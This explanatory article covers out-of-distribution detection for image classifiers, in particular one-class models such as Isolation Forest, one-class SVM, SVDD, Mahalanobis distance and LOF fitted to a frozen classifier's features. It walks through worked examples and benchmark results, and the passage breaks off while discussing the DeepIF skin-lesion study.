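# One-class models on classifier and autoencoder features for rejecting unfamiliar images

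## Why does an image classifier need a separate test for unfamiliar images?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from labeled examples to sort images into a fixed list of classes. It gives every image a label from that list, including images that belong to none of the classes. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to catch such images before anyone relies on their labels. One family of methods leaves the trained classifier unchanged and adds a second, much simpler model that compares the numbers the classifier computes for a new image with those it computed for the training images. If the new numbers look unusual, the system rejects the image.

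A familiar (in-distribution) input comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, while an unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) input comes from any other distribution. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) gives an example from stream ecology. The BugID project built a classifier for 54 classes of freshwater invertebrates, whose numbers indicate a stream's health, and it reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and nets also collect small rocks, leaves and trash. The classifier assigned every image to one of its 54 classes, even when the image showed something else. Dietterich concluded that it was unusable without a way to handle such images.

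### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to them, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A layer's outputs are the image's features at that layer. Early features tend to respond to edges and textures, while later features respond to combinations that helped distinguish the training classes. From the last set of features, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving positive probabilities that add up to one. The network's "confidence" is the largest of these probabilities.

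Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives a photograph logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 95% and 5%. An airplane with logits of −2 for cat and −5 for dog, which is weak support for either, gets the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. All the probability must be split between cats and dogs, with none left for "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the example of an airplane in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and point out that it may well get a confident label if it contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. Training rewarded the network only for telling cats from dogs, not for learning what else characterizes a cat.

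### The simplest test and how to score it

The network may still be less confident on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) therefore proposed rejecting an image when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming the field and with this baseline, which it describes as hard to beat.

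Like every test of this kind, it uses an outlier score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and a rejection threshold. Here the score is one minus the highest probability, and the system gives no answer when the score is above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of new inputs of familiar kinds that the test rejects, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts.

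Five familiar images might have outlier scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four unfamiliar ones might have scores of 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 rejects one of the five familiar images (a false-alarm rate of 20%) and accepts one of the four unfamiliar ones (a miss rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but doubles the miss rate to 50%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The nine images form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

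Papers often also report the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, called "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR95. This name makes sense only if familiar images count as the positive class, but some authors, including Dietterich, count unfamiliar images as positive. None of these figures depends on how common unfamiliar images are, though that matters a good deal in use. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, a 5% false-alarm rate means about fifty wrong rejections for at most one correct rejection.

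Experiments reuse a handful of image collections:

- MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits in gray.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and number, in 100 classes.
- SVHN: house numbers cropped from street photographs.
- TinyImageNet: a shrunken 200-class selection from ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs.
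- LSUN: scenes such as classrooms and bedrooms.
- HAM10000: about 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions.

Researchers usually train on one collection of images and present another as unfamiliar. The alternative is to hold back some classes of a single collection during training. Dietterich considers the first procedure easier, because two collections differ in their overall image statistics, and less realistic, because a postal system that reads digits is unlikely to receive pictures of clothes.

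On such data, the softmax confidence is misleading as a probability but still ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones fairly well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, but the AUROC was 0.90 because most real digits got even higher confidence. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 0.95.

A test can rank images fairly well and still miss many unfamiliar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, ran the test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.85, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the test missed 78% of the house numbers. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, it missed 87%. Newer networks still have this problem. Li and colleagues tried 14 models trained on ImageNet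 and found that tests based on the logits, including this one, missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that the architecture is part of the problem. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. When almost any input *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit has the form α*s* + *b*, with constants *s* and *b* for each class. The gap between the logit with the largest *s* and the others then grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of that class approaches one. The network therefore becomes more confident as the input moves further from the training data along that line.

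The theorem does not directly cover images, because it needs unbounded inputs and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The paper acknowledges this and reports a test of how much it matters. Noise images were scaled until the classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, then projected back into the range of valid pixels. At least 98.7% of the projected images still got a confidence above 95%.

A classifier trained to be unsure about some strange images can still miss others, especially those that resemble its training images. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way on noise, some of it altered to provoke high confidence. Its miss rate on SVHN fell from 78% to 12%, but it stayed at 71% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images. Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated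 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the classifier will choose an extra class of a suitable form far from the training data, but an unfamiliar photograph need not be far away in that sense. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "else" class. It recognized bottles and cans as strange, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

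### Learning from familiar examples alone

Any method that trains on unfamiliar images faces the difficulty of choosing them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) notes that there can be infinitely many, and Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warn that the outliers used in training may not resemble those encountered in the application. One-class classification avoids this choice by training without outliers.

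*One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) illustrates the idea with apples and pears. An ordinary classifier learns to tell them apart, while a one-class model learns a boundary around both and treats anything outside it, such as rotten fruit or dirt, as an outlier. Tax traces the term to *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (1993), in which Moya wanted a network to pick out targets in radar images. Moya had already used the phrase for experiments on image data in *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*. She argued that many networks fail at target recognition because their decision boundaries are open. A one-class boundary must be closed, because an open line between apples and pears leaves every object, however unlike either fruit, on one side or the other.

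Every one-class model draws its boundary without examples of outliers, so it has to assume something about where they lie, whether or not that assumption is stated. Tax points out that familiar data can be used to estimate only the false-alarm rate, because the miss rate depends on outliers that nobody has collected. To keep the model from accepting everything, Tax assumes that outliers are spread evenly through the space, in which case the best boundary is the one that encloses the familiar data in the smallest volume. If the real outliers are clustered somewhere, a different boundary would work better, but the training data can't show which one.

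The setting also differs from outlier detection. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) explain in *One-Class Classification* that the data in outlier detection are an unlabeled mixture of normal and abnormal cases. One-class training assumes that all the examples are normal. Perera and colleagues also report that most one-class methods since 2017 use features from deep networks, and that some simply fit a classical one-class model to those features.

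This combination is easy to build on an existing classifier. The developer freezes the classifier, runs the training images through it and records each image's features at a chosen layer. The developer then fits a one-class model to these feature vectors, such as an Isolation Forest, which treats a point as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. The scores of familiar images are used to set the rejection threshold. When a new image arrives, one pass through the classifier produces both a label and a feature vector, and the one-class model computes an outlier score from the vector. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system returns the label. Otherwise it refuses or passes the image to a person. Because the classifier is unchanged, its labels stay the same, but the system returns them for a smaller share of its inputs, called its coverage.

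### Three kinds of trouble

"Unusual image" can mean several things, and a rejection is not equally welcome for all of them.

An image may show a class of object the classifier wasn't trained on, which researchers call semantic shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. None of the food labels is right, so the system should refuse to choose one.

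An image may also show a known class under new conditions, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time with one that encounters familiar objects at night. At night, the correct label is still among those the classifier can choose, although it may choose wrongly more often. Li and colleagues argue that users often want a classifier to handle such changes, for example in scans from another hospital, and would gain little from a warning alone.

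Finally, the image may be familiar but ambiguous, like a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. It comes from the same distribution as the training data, and more data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. A low softmax probability is correct for such an image, so it is a poor sign of unfamiliarity.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed how softmax outputs can confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. They added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST and measured the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but on pictures of clothing it could take any value, and for the same picture it differed between networks trained on the same data. They then fitted a simple density model, with one Gaussian per class, to the trained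 network's features. This model separated clothing from digits and was largely unaffected by ambiguity. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) also found that softmax scores caught ambiguous inputs, while scores based on distance in feature space caught only unfamiliar ones.

The ambiguous digits do favor features over entropy. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) observes that they justify low confidence on much of the training set, which weakens entropy as a warning sign. On ordinary photographs, the advantage of features is smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for features and 0.944 for entropy on SVHN, and 0.913 and 0.894 on CIFAR-100. Their networks were also trained with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. In two older architectures without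 that constraint, the features of clothes and digits overlapped, a failure known as feature collapse, and the density model could not tell them apart.

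## How do one-class models measure how unusual a point is?

A layer with 512 features turns each training image into a point in 512-dimensional space. Most one-class models are older than today's deep networks and work on any table of numbers, so an example with one or two features is enough to show how they score a new point.

### Isolation Forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou's *Isolation Forest* (2008) uses random cuts to separate points from the rest of the data. Outliers are few and different, so the cuts should separate them early. Most detectors instead describe the familiar data and then look for points that don't fit the description. In an illustration from the paper, reproduced in Hîji's lecture slides *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, isolating an outlier takes four random cuts, while isolating a point in the middle of the data takes twelve.

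The algorithm builds one tree of cuts as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training points, by default 256 of them.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a random split value between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample. Points below it go left and the others go right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side, using only the points that remain there. Stop when a side holds a single point or several identical ones, or when the path reaches a height limit. The limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, which makes 8 cuts for 256 points.

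It then starts again with a new subsample, and by default stops at 100 trees. To score a new point *x*, it sends the point down every tree and counts the cuts on the way, which gives the path length *h*(*x*). If the height limit has left *m* training points together at the end of the path, the algorithm adds *c*(*m*), an estimate of the cuts still missing. It averages *h* over the trees and converts the average E[*h*(*x*)] into a score:

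score(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(*n*)), with *c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *n* is the subsample size and *H*(*i*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*, roughly ln(*i*) + 0.577. *c*(*n*) is the average path length in a random tree of *n* points, which Liu and colleagues took from the theory of binary search trees. *Outlier Ensemble Based on Isolation Forest* (Chaabouni and Boujelben, 2025) sets *c*(2) to 1 and *c*(1) to 0 because the logarithm is a poor approximation for very small *n*.

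For 256 points, *H*(255) is about 6.12 and *c* is about 10.2. A point with an average path of 6 scores 2^(−6/10.2), or about 0.67, and one with an average path of 12 scores about 0.44. A path can reach 12 despite the limit of 8 cuts because a point that ends up among eleven training points gets 8 + *c*(11), or about 12. An average path equal to *c* gives exactly 0.5. With the default settings, no path is shorter than 1 or longer than about 18, so all scores lie between 0.29 and 0.93. Some software reverses the sign, so that in the *IsolationForest example* from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, higher values mean more normal points.

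### Four points by hand

Take four training points with two features each: A at (1, 1), B at (2, 3), C at (3, 2) and O at (9, 9). On either feature the four values are 1, 2, 3 and 9. The first split value therefore falls between 3 and 9 with probability 6/8, and O is alone after one cut. With probability 1/8 the split falls between 1 and 2 and separates A from the rest, after which O needs 8/7 further cuts on average. With probability 1/8 it falls between 2 and 3 and leaves two pairs, and O needs one more cut. The average path for O is 6/8 × 1 + 1/8 × (1 + 8/7) + 1/8 × 2, or 1.27. The same bookkeeping for the other points, with *c*(4) = 2.17, gives these scores:

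| Point | Average path | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| O (9, 9) | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| A (1, 1) | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| B (2, 3) and C (3, 2) | 2.68 | 0.42 |

A one-class model would not have O in its training data. If the algorithm builds its trees from A, B and C alone, it never cuts beyond 3 on either feature, so O falls on the outer side of every cut, together with whichever training point is outermost there. O's average path is then 1.5 and its score is 0.54, the same as A's. A point at (900, 900) would score no higher.

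Three training points exaggerate the problem. In a realistic forest, points at the edge of the data have short paths, so a point beyond the edge in many features still gets a high score. But the score has a ceiling and doesn't show how far beyond the edge the point lies. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, observed that the average score for a round cloud of points rose with distance from the center and then leveled off. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reported that the method works well when the training set contains no anomalies. Clean training data also prevents masking, in which numerous outliers form a dense cluster and lengthen one another's paths, because the unfamiliar images take no part in building the trees.

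### Drawing a boundary

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a region that holds most of the training points. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) aimed to find a simple region that a new point of the familiar kind would fall outside with a preset probability, ν (nu).

The method relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*s*²), where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. It equals 1 for identical points, 0.37 at distance *s* and 0.02 at distance 2*s*. With the sign arranged so that higher means more unusual, the score of a new point *x* is

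score(*x*) = ρ − Σ α*ᵢ* *k*(*xᵢ*, *x*)

Training determines the constant ρ and a weight α*ᵢ* for each training point *xᵢ*. Most weights are usually zero, and the points with positive weights are called support vectors. A new point that resembles enough support vectors gets a negative score and lies inside the region. If a point is far from all of them, every similarity is close to zero and the score approaches ρ. This score therefore has an upper limit too.

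To find the weights, the method uses the fact that such a kernel equals an inner product between transformed points Φ(*x*) in a space with many more dimensions. In that space it looks for a flat boundary, with direction *w*, that has the transformed training points on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. It minimizes

½‖*w*‖² − ρ + (1/(ν*n*)) Σ ξ*ᵢ*, subject to *w*·Φ(*xᵢ*) ≥ ρ − ξ*ᵢ* and ξ*ᵢ* ≥ 0

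where *n* is now the number of training points and ξ*ᵢ* is the amount by which point *i* falls short of the boundary. A small ν makes each shortfall expensive. At the solution, at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the region and at least a fraction ν are support vectors. With 10,000 training images and ν = 0.05, at most 500 images lie outside, so ν also sets a rejection threshold. The figure is a bound, and Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, describe ν accordingly as a limit on the probability that a familiar point falls outside.

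Tax encloses the data in a sphere instead, a method he named support vector data description (SVDD). It chooses a center *a* and a radius *R* that minimize

*R*² + *C* Σ ξ*ᵢ*, subject to ‖*xᵢ* − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξ*ᵢ* and ξ*ᵢ* ≥ 0

The constant *C* sets the penalty for leaving a training point outside the sphere. A point's outlier score is its squared distance from the center minus *R*². The center is a weighted average of the training points, in which points inside the sphere have weight zero and points outside have weight *C*. Because the weights add up to one, at most 1/*C* points can lie outside. With 10,000 images and *C* = 0.002, the maximum is again 500, so *C* limits the number of training points outside, as ν does.

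A sphere fits many datasets badly. For instance, a sphere around a banana-shaped cloud of points also encloses the empty space in the bend. Tax therefore replaces the inner products in the calculation with a kernel, which amounts to fitting the sphere in a transformed space. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 on 512 features has the same effect as computing 131,841 products of features, without computing any of them. However, Tax found that polynomial kernels lose their sensitivity to direction when the data lie far from the origin. Features after a ReLU are never negative, so a developer would have to center them first. With the Gaussian kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*) is 1 for every point, and the squared distance from the center becomes a constant minus 2 Σ α*ᵢ* *k*(*xᵢ*, *x*). This has the same form as the one-class SVM's score, and Tax shows that the two methods then give similar solutions.

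### Measuring distance

A simpler rule measures the straight-line distance from a new point to the closest training point, called the nearest-neighbor distance. Using the *k*-th closest point instead gives a steadier result. The rule requires similar images to have nearby features, but the familiar data can have any shape.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point *x* lies from the mean μ of the training points, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Its square is (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the features usually rise and fall together, and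 at (2, −2) one is high while the other is low. Using a single mean assumes that the training points form one ellipsoidal cloud. With a classifier, a developer can instead compute a mean for each class and take the smallest distance.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) allows for clusters of different density. It compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. The calculation has three parts, for a chosen number of neighbors *k*:

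- The reachability distance of point *x* from a neighbor *y* is the distance between them, or the distance from *y* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbor if that is larger.
- The local density of *x* is one divided by its average reachability distance from its *k* nearest neighbors.
- The LOF score is the average local density of those neighbors divided by the local density of *x*.

A score near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors', and a much higher score marks an outlier.

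Suppose the data have one feature, *k* is 2, and the training points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and at 100, 110, 120, 130. New points at 8 and 135 are both 5 from the nearest training point, so nearest-neighbor distance gives them the same score. LOF gives them different scores. Training points in the tight group all have a local density of 1/1.5, and the point at 8 has a density of 1/5.5, so its LOF score is 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7. Training points in the loose group all have a density of 1/15, and the point at 135 has a density of 1/17.5, so its score is about 1.2. LOF has no universal cutoff, because a score of 1.1 can indicate an outlier in one dataset while a score of 2 is ordinary in another.

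### Hundreds of correlated features

The models need very different amounts of computation. The table assumes 50,000 training images with 512 features each and, for the SVM, ν = 0.05.

| Model | What it assumes about familiar data | Work for one new image |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Random cuts need many steps to isolate a familiar point | At most 800 comparisons |
| Mahalanobis distance | One ellipsoidal cloud, or one for each class | About 260,000 multiplications for each mean |
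| One-class SVM, SVDD | A region that one similarity scale *s* can describe | At least 1.3 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbor, LOF | Familiar points have close neighbors (for LOF, relative to the local density) | About 26 million multiplications |

The methods differ even more in speed during training. An Isolation Forest uses 256 points per tree however large the training set is, while the kernel methods may have to compare up to 1.25 billion pairs of images. But a large image classifier performs billions of multiplications per image, so even an exhaustive neighbor search adds little to the total time. The one-class model's speed matters more when the classifier is small or when developers refit the model often.

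Correlated features affect the models in different ways. If a hundred features all respond to fur, an Isolation Forest picks any one of the hundred a hundred times as often as it picks a given feature with no duplicates. Straight-line distance counts the same difference a hundred times, which affects nearest neighbors, LOF and the Gaussian kernel because they use that distance. Tax notes that distance-based methods also need well-scaled features, since a feature with a large range would otherwise dominate. Changes of scale don't affect an Isolation Forest, because it draws each split value from the feature's own range.

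Mahalanobis distance corrects for both scale and correlation, but it requires estimating 131,328 variances and covariances for 512 features. If there are fewer training images than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more images, directions in which the data hardly vary get large weights based on very little evidence. A common precaution is to add a small constant to every variance.

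Large numbers of irrelevant features cause another problem. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* describes how noise from many dimensions dilutes a deviation that appears in only a few. Suppose 512 independent features each have variance 1, and an unfamiliar image is shifted by 4 in five of them, which is extreme for each. The squared distance between two familiar images averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 64, and the shift adds only 80. The shift stands out more when distance is measured from the mean, because the squared distances of familiar images then average 512 with a standard deviation of 32.

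An Isolation Forest does poorly on such an image. A path of eight cuts uses one of the five shifted features with a probability of at most 7.5%, so more than nine trees in ten provide no information about the shift. If the image were unusual in a hundred features, this maximum would rise to 82%. Liu and colleagues reported that their method works despite many irrelevant features, but it evidently needs either reasonably common unusual features or very many trees.

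### Where straight cuts go wrong

Each cut in an Isolation Forest uses a single feature, so in two dimensions all cuts are horizontal or vertical. Hariri and colleagues mapped the scores for a round cloud of points centered on (0, 0). The scores should depend only on distance from the center, but the map showed bands of low scores extending from the cloud along both axes. A point near (4, 0) has an ordinary value on the second feature, and the many cuts made near that value lengthen the point's path, which lowers its score. A point near (3, 3) is about as far from the center but gets a higher score because it is unusual on both features.

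With two clusters, the bands cross. When Hariri and colleagues placed clusters around (0, 10) and (10, 0), low scores also appeared around (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. They called these "ghost" clusters. Each coordinate there is common in the training data, but the combination is new. A classifier could easily produce this arrangement. If one feature responds to cats and another to dogs, training images are high on one and low on the other, while an airplane may be low on both and land in a ghost cluster. The point (2, −2) in the Mahalanobis example is hard to detect for the same reason, since neither value is unusual alone.

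Outliers close to a dense cluster are also difficult to detect. Chaabouni and Boujelben call an outlier local if it lies farther from its nearest neighbor than is usual in the densest cluster, but not farther than is usual in the sparsest. They generated two clusters and added two distant outliers and four local ones. An Isolation Forest with the default settings scored the distant outliers at about 0.74 and the local ones between 0.55 and 0.58. It classified the local outliers as normal because their scores were below 0.6, the threshold that the paper attributes to the method's inventors. LOF scored the local outliers between 1.45 and 1.73 and detected all four. Chaabouni and Boujelben designed the example to show this weakness of Isolation Forest, and part of the failure comes from the fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.55 would have detected all six outliers, but it would also have rejected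 any familiar points that score above it.

### Slanted cuts and random networks

Hariri and colleagues' Extended Isolation Forest keeps the trees and the scoring formula but allows sloped cuts. At each step it draws a random direction *v*, with components from a standard normal distribution, and a random point *p* within the range of the remaining data. A point *x* goes left if (*x* − *p*)·*v* ≤ 0 and right otherwise. Setting some components of *v* to zero limits the number of features that each cut combines. With only one nonzero component, the method is the ordinary Isolation Forest.

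The bands and ghost clusters disappeared from the maps. Hariri and colleagues then built both kinds of forest on 2,000 familiar points and tested them with 200 added anomalies. The AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.999 for one round cluster, from 0.869 to 0.999 for two, and from 0.809 to 0.924 for points along a wave.

The gains on real data were smaller. Across four benchmark datasets with 6 to 36 features, the AUROC rose by 0.003 to 0.064. The paper lists a fifth dataset, ForestCover, but its four figures are identical to those for the wave, which looks like a copying error. All of these datasets have far fewer features than a classifier's feature layer. Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time, but with 512 features a fully sloping cut needs 512 multiplications, while an ordinary one needs one comparison.

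Hîji explains that in high dimensions, the random point *p* is also more likely to produce a cut with all the data on one side, which wastes a step. The Generalized Isolation Forest avoids this by projecting the data onto the direction *v* and then drawing the split value between the smallest and largest projections. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) draws *v* so that cuts favor some directions, which makes the forest more sensitive to chosen features. This could help a developer who knows which features matter, but that is seldom obvious in a classifier's later layers.

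Other variants abandon sloping cuts or change what they measure. *PIDForest*, by Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, scores a point by the sparsest box that contains it, where a box may restrict only a few of the features. iNNE draws a sphere around each point of a subsample, reaching to that point's nearest neighbor. It then compares the radius of the smallest sphere containing a new point with the radius of the neighboring sphere, which makes the score local, as in LOF. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey by Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), compared iNNE with Isolation Forest, using the best settings found for each. On two artificial datasets, iNNE separated the outliers perfectly, while Isolation Forest reached AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99. On one of these datasets, however, Isolation Forest's area under the precision–recall curve, which drops when familiar points are mixed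 in among the highest scores, was only 0.46. Ting, who co-wrote the survey, helped invent both methods.

Sloping cuts are still flat, and some outliers need curved ones. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of outliers inside a ring of familiar points. No single line separates them from the ring, and separating them with several lines makes the path as long as a familiar point's. The method passes the data through many small, untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network produces a different distorted version of the data, and in some versions the outliers lie at the edge. The method grows ordinary isolation trees on every version and averages over all of them. The score also depends on how far the point lies from the split values along its path.

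Xu and colleagues report clear improvements over Isolation Forest and its earlier variants on tables, graphs and time series. An Isolation Forest on a classifier's features already has a similar structure, since the classifier transforms the pixels nonlinearly before the trees split the data. But it uses one trained network instead of many random ones, so it can't average out the bands and ghost clusters over several versions of the data. A deep variant could also be fitted on the classifier's features, but the extra networks would have to run on every image.

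## Which layer of the classifier should the one-class model read?

A classifier with 40 layers computes 40 sets of features, and a one-class model can read any of them, even the softmax probabilities at the end. Of two early papers on the method, one got its best results from a layer well before the end of the network, and the other from the last convolutional layer. Later experiments suggest that each layer suited that paper's data, because the best layer depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones.

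### From a grid to a single number

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, which shows how strongly the filter responds at each position. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions outputs 65,536 numbers, far more than a one-class model handles well.

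Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, replaced each channel with the average size of its values:

*q*(*k*) = (1/(*wh*)) Σ |*f*(*i*, *j*, *k*)|

Here *f*(*i*, *j*, *k*) is the value of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and *w* and *h* are the width and height of the grid. The formula reduces the 65,536 numbers to 64.

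Averaging loses the position of a response and how concentrated it was. For example, channel values of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 2. A small object that excites a filter strongly in one place can therefore look the same as a faint texture that covers the whole image. The maximum would distinguish the two, giving 8 and 2, but it ignores all positions except one. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared averages and maxima over windows of several sizes and over the whole grid, and found that averaging the whole grid worked best.

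### A search that favored earlier layers

Abdelzad and colleagues then looked for the layer whose averaged features best separate familiar from unfamiliar images:

1. Record the averaged features of all training images at one layer.
2. Fit a one-class SVM to them, with a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.001, so that at most one training image in a thousand lies outside the region.
3. Score the familiar test images and a set of unfamiliar images.
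4. Set the threshold to reject 5% of the familiar images, and average this false-alarm rate with the miss rate.
5. Repeat for every layer and keep the one with the lowest average.

One of their classifiers was a 44-layer ResNet, a convolutional network in which shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the search selected the thirteenth "residual layer". At a 5% false-alarm rate, the SVM on this layer missed 7.93% of TinyImageNet images, while the maximum softmax probability missed 36.15%. On LSUN the miss rates were 2.5% and 27.8%, and on SVHN 4.4% and 21.2%. The SVM missed no images of random noise.

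The advantage was smaller with VGG-16, an older convolutional network without shortcuts. On TinyImageNet its SVM missed 25.6%, against 35.5% for softmax. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, these figures rose to 51.9% and 63.6%. Here ODIN, a method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, missed slightly less than the SVM, at 50.7%. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. When Abdelzad and colleagues added this image change to their SVM, the ResNet's miss rate on TinyImageNet fell from 7.93% to 5.47%. But they tuned the size of the change on a fifth of the unfamiliar images, so 7.93% is the fairer figure for a detector that is supposed to work without such images.

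Abdelzad and colleagues' explanation is that the last layers extract whatever separates the classes, while earlier layers describe the images more generally. In their two-dimensional maps of the ResNet's features just before the logits, the CIFAR-10 images formed ten small clusters, one per class, and the unfamiliar images formed a large cluster of their own. At the thirteenth layer, the CIFAR-10 images formed a single cluster with the unfamiliar images around it. A one-class model can enclose that single cluster more easily than ten separate ones.

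The paper calls all the chosen layers early, but this description fits VGG-16 better than the ResNet. The layers chosen for VGG-16 were both close to the input: the second convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 and the first pooling layer on CIFAR-100. A 44-layer ResNet of this type normally has 21 blocks, so if "residual layer" means a block, the thirteenth is past the middle of the network and the ninth, chosen on CIFAR-100, is just before the middle.

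The third step of the search uses unfamiliar images, so a layer chosen with TinyImageNet might not suit other datasets. Abdelzad and colleagues reply that the choice hardly depends on the dataset. They repeated the search with TinyImageNet, LSUN, SVHN and iSUN (another collection of scenes), and the thirteenth layer came out best every time. The SVM is also fitted without using the unfamiliar images.

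This answer is based on only one network and one familiar dataset. More importantly, all four collections differ from CIFAR-10 in more than the objects they show. Three contain larger photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and the fourth contains house numbers. Results on them therefore don't show which layer would be best for a new kind of animal photographed and processed in the same way as the animals in CIFAR-10.

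### One forest for each diagnosis

A dermatology classifier faces something closer to that situation, because a disease missing from its training set may look much like the ones in it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2020), a different team from the Li and colleagues cited above, studied this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*, using a method they called DeepIF. They ran the experiment eight times, each time holding out a different one of their eight diagnostic classes as the unfamiliar one. They call the dataset HAM10000, but its 25,331 images in eight classes match the larger ISIC 2019 collection, which includes HAM10000.

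In each run, they trained a 152-layer ResNet on 90% of the images from the seven remaining classes and kept the other 10% as familiar test images. They then froze the network and fitted seven Isolation Forests of 200 trees, one per class, to the features of the last convolutional layer. Each forest gives a new image an outlier score, and DeepIF keeps the lowest, so an image counts as unusual only if it is unusual for every known diagnosis.

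DeepIF was meant to improve on the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that each class forms a single ellipsoidal cloud. A forest doesn't make this assumption, which may fail because lesions with the same diagnosis can look very different. Because each forest is trained on only one class, ghost clusters should also be less of a problem, though they could still arise between subgroups of that class.

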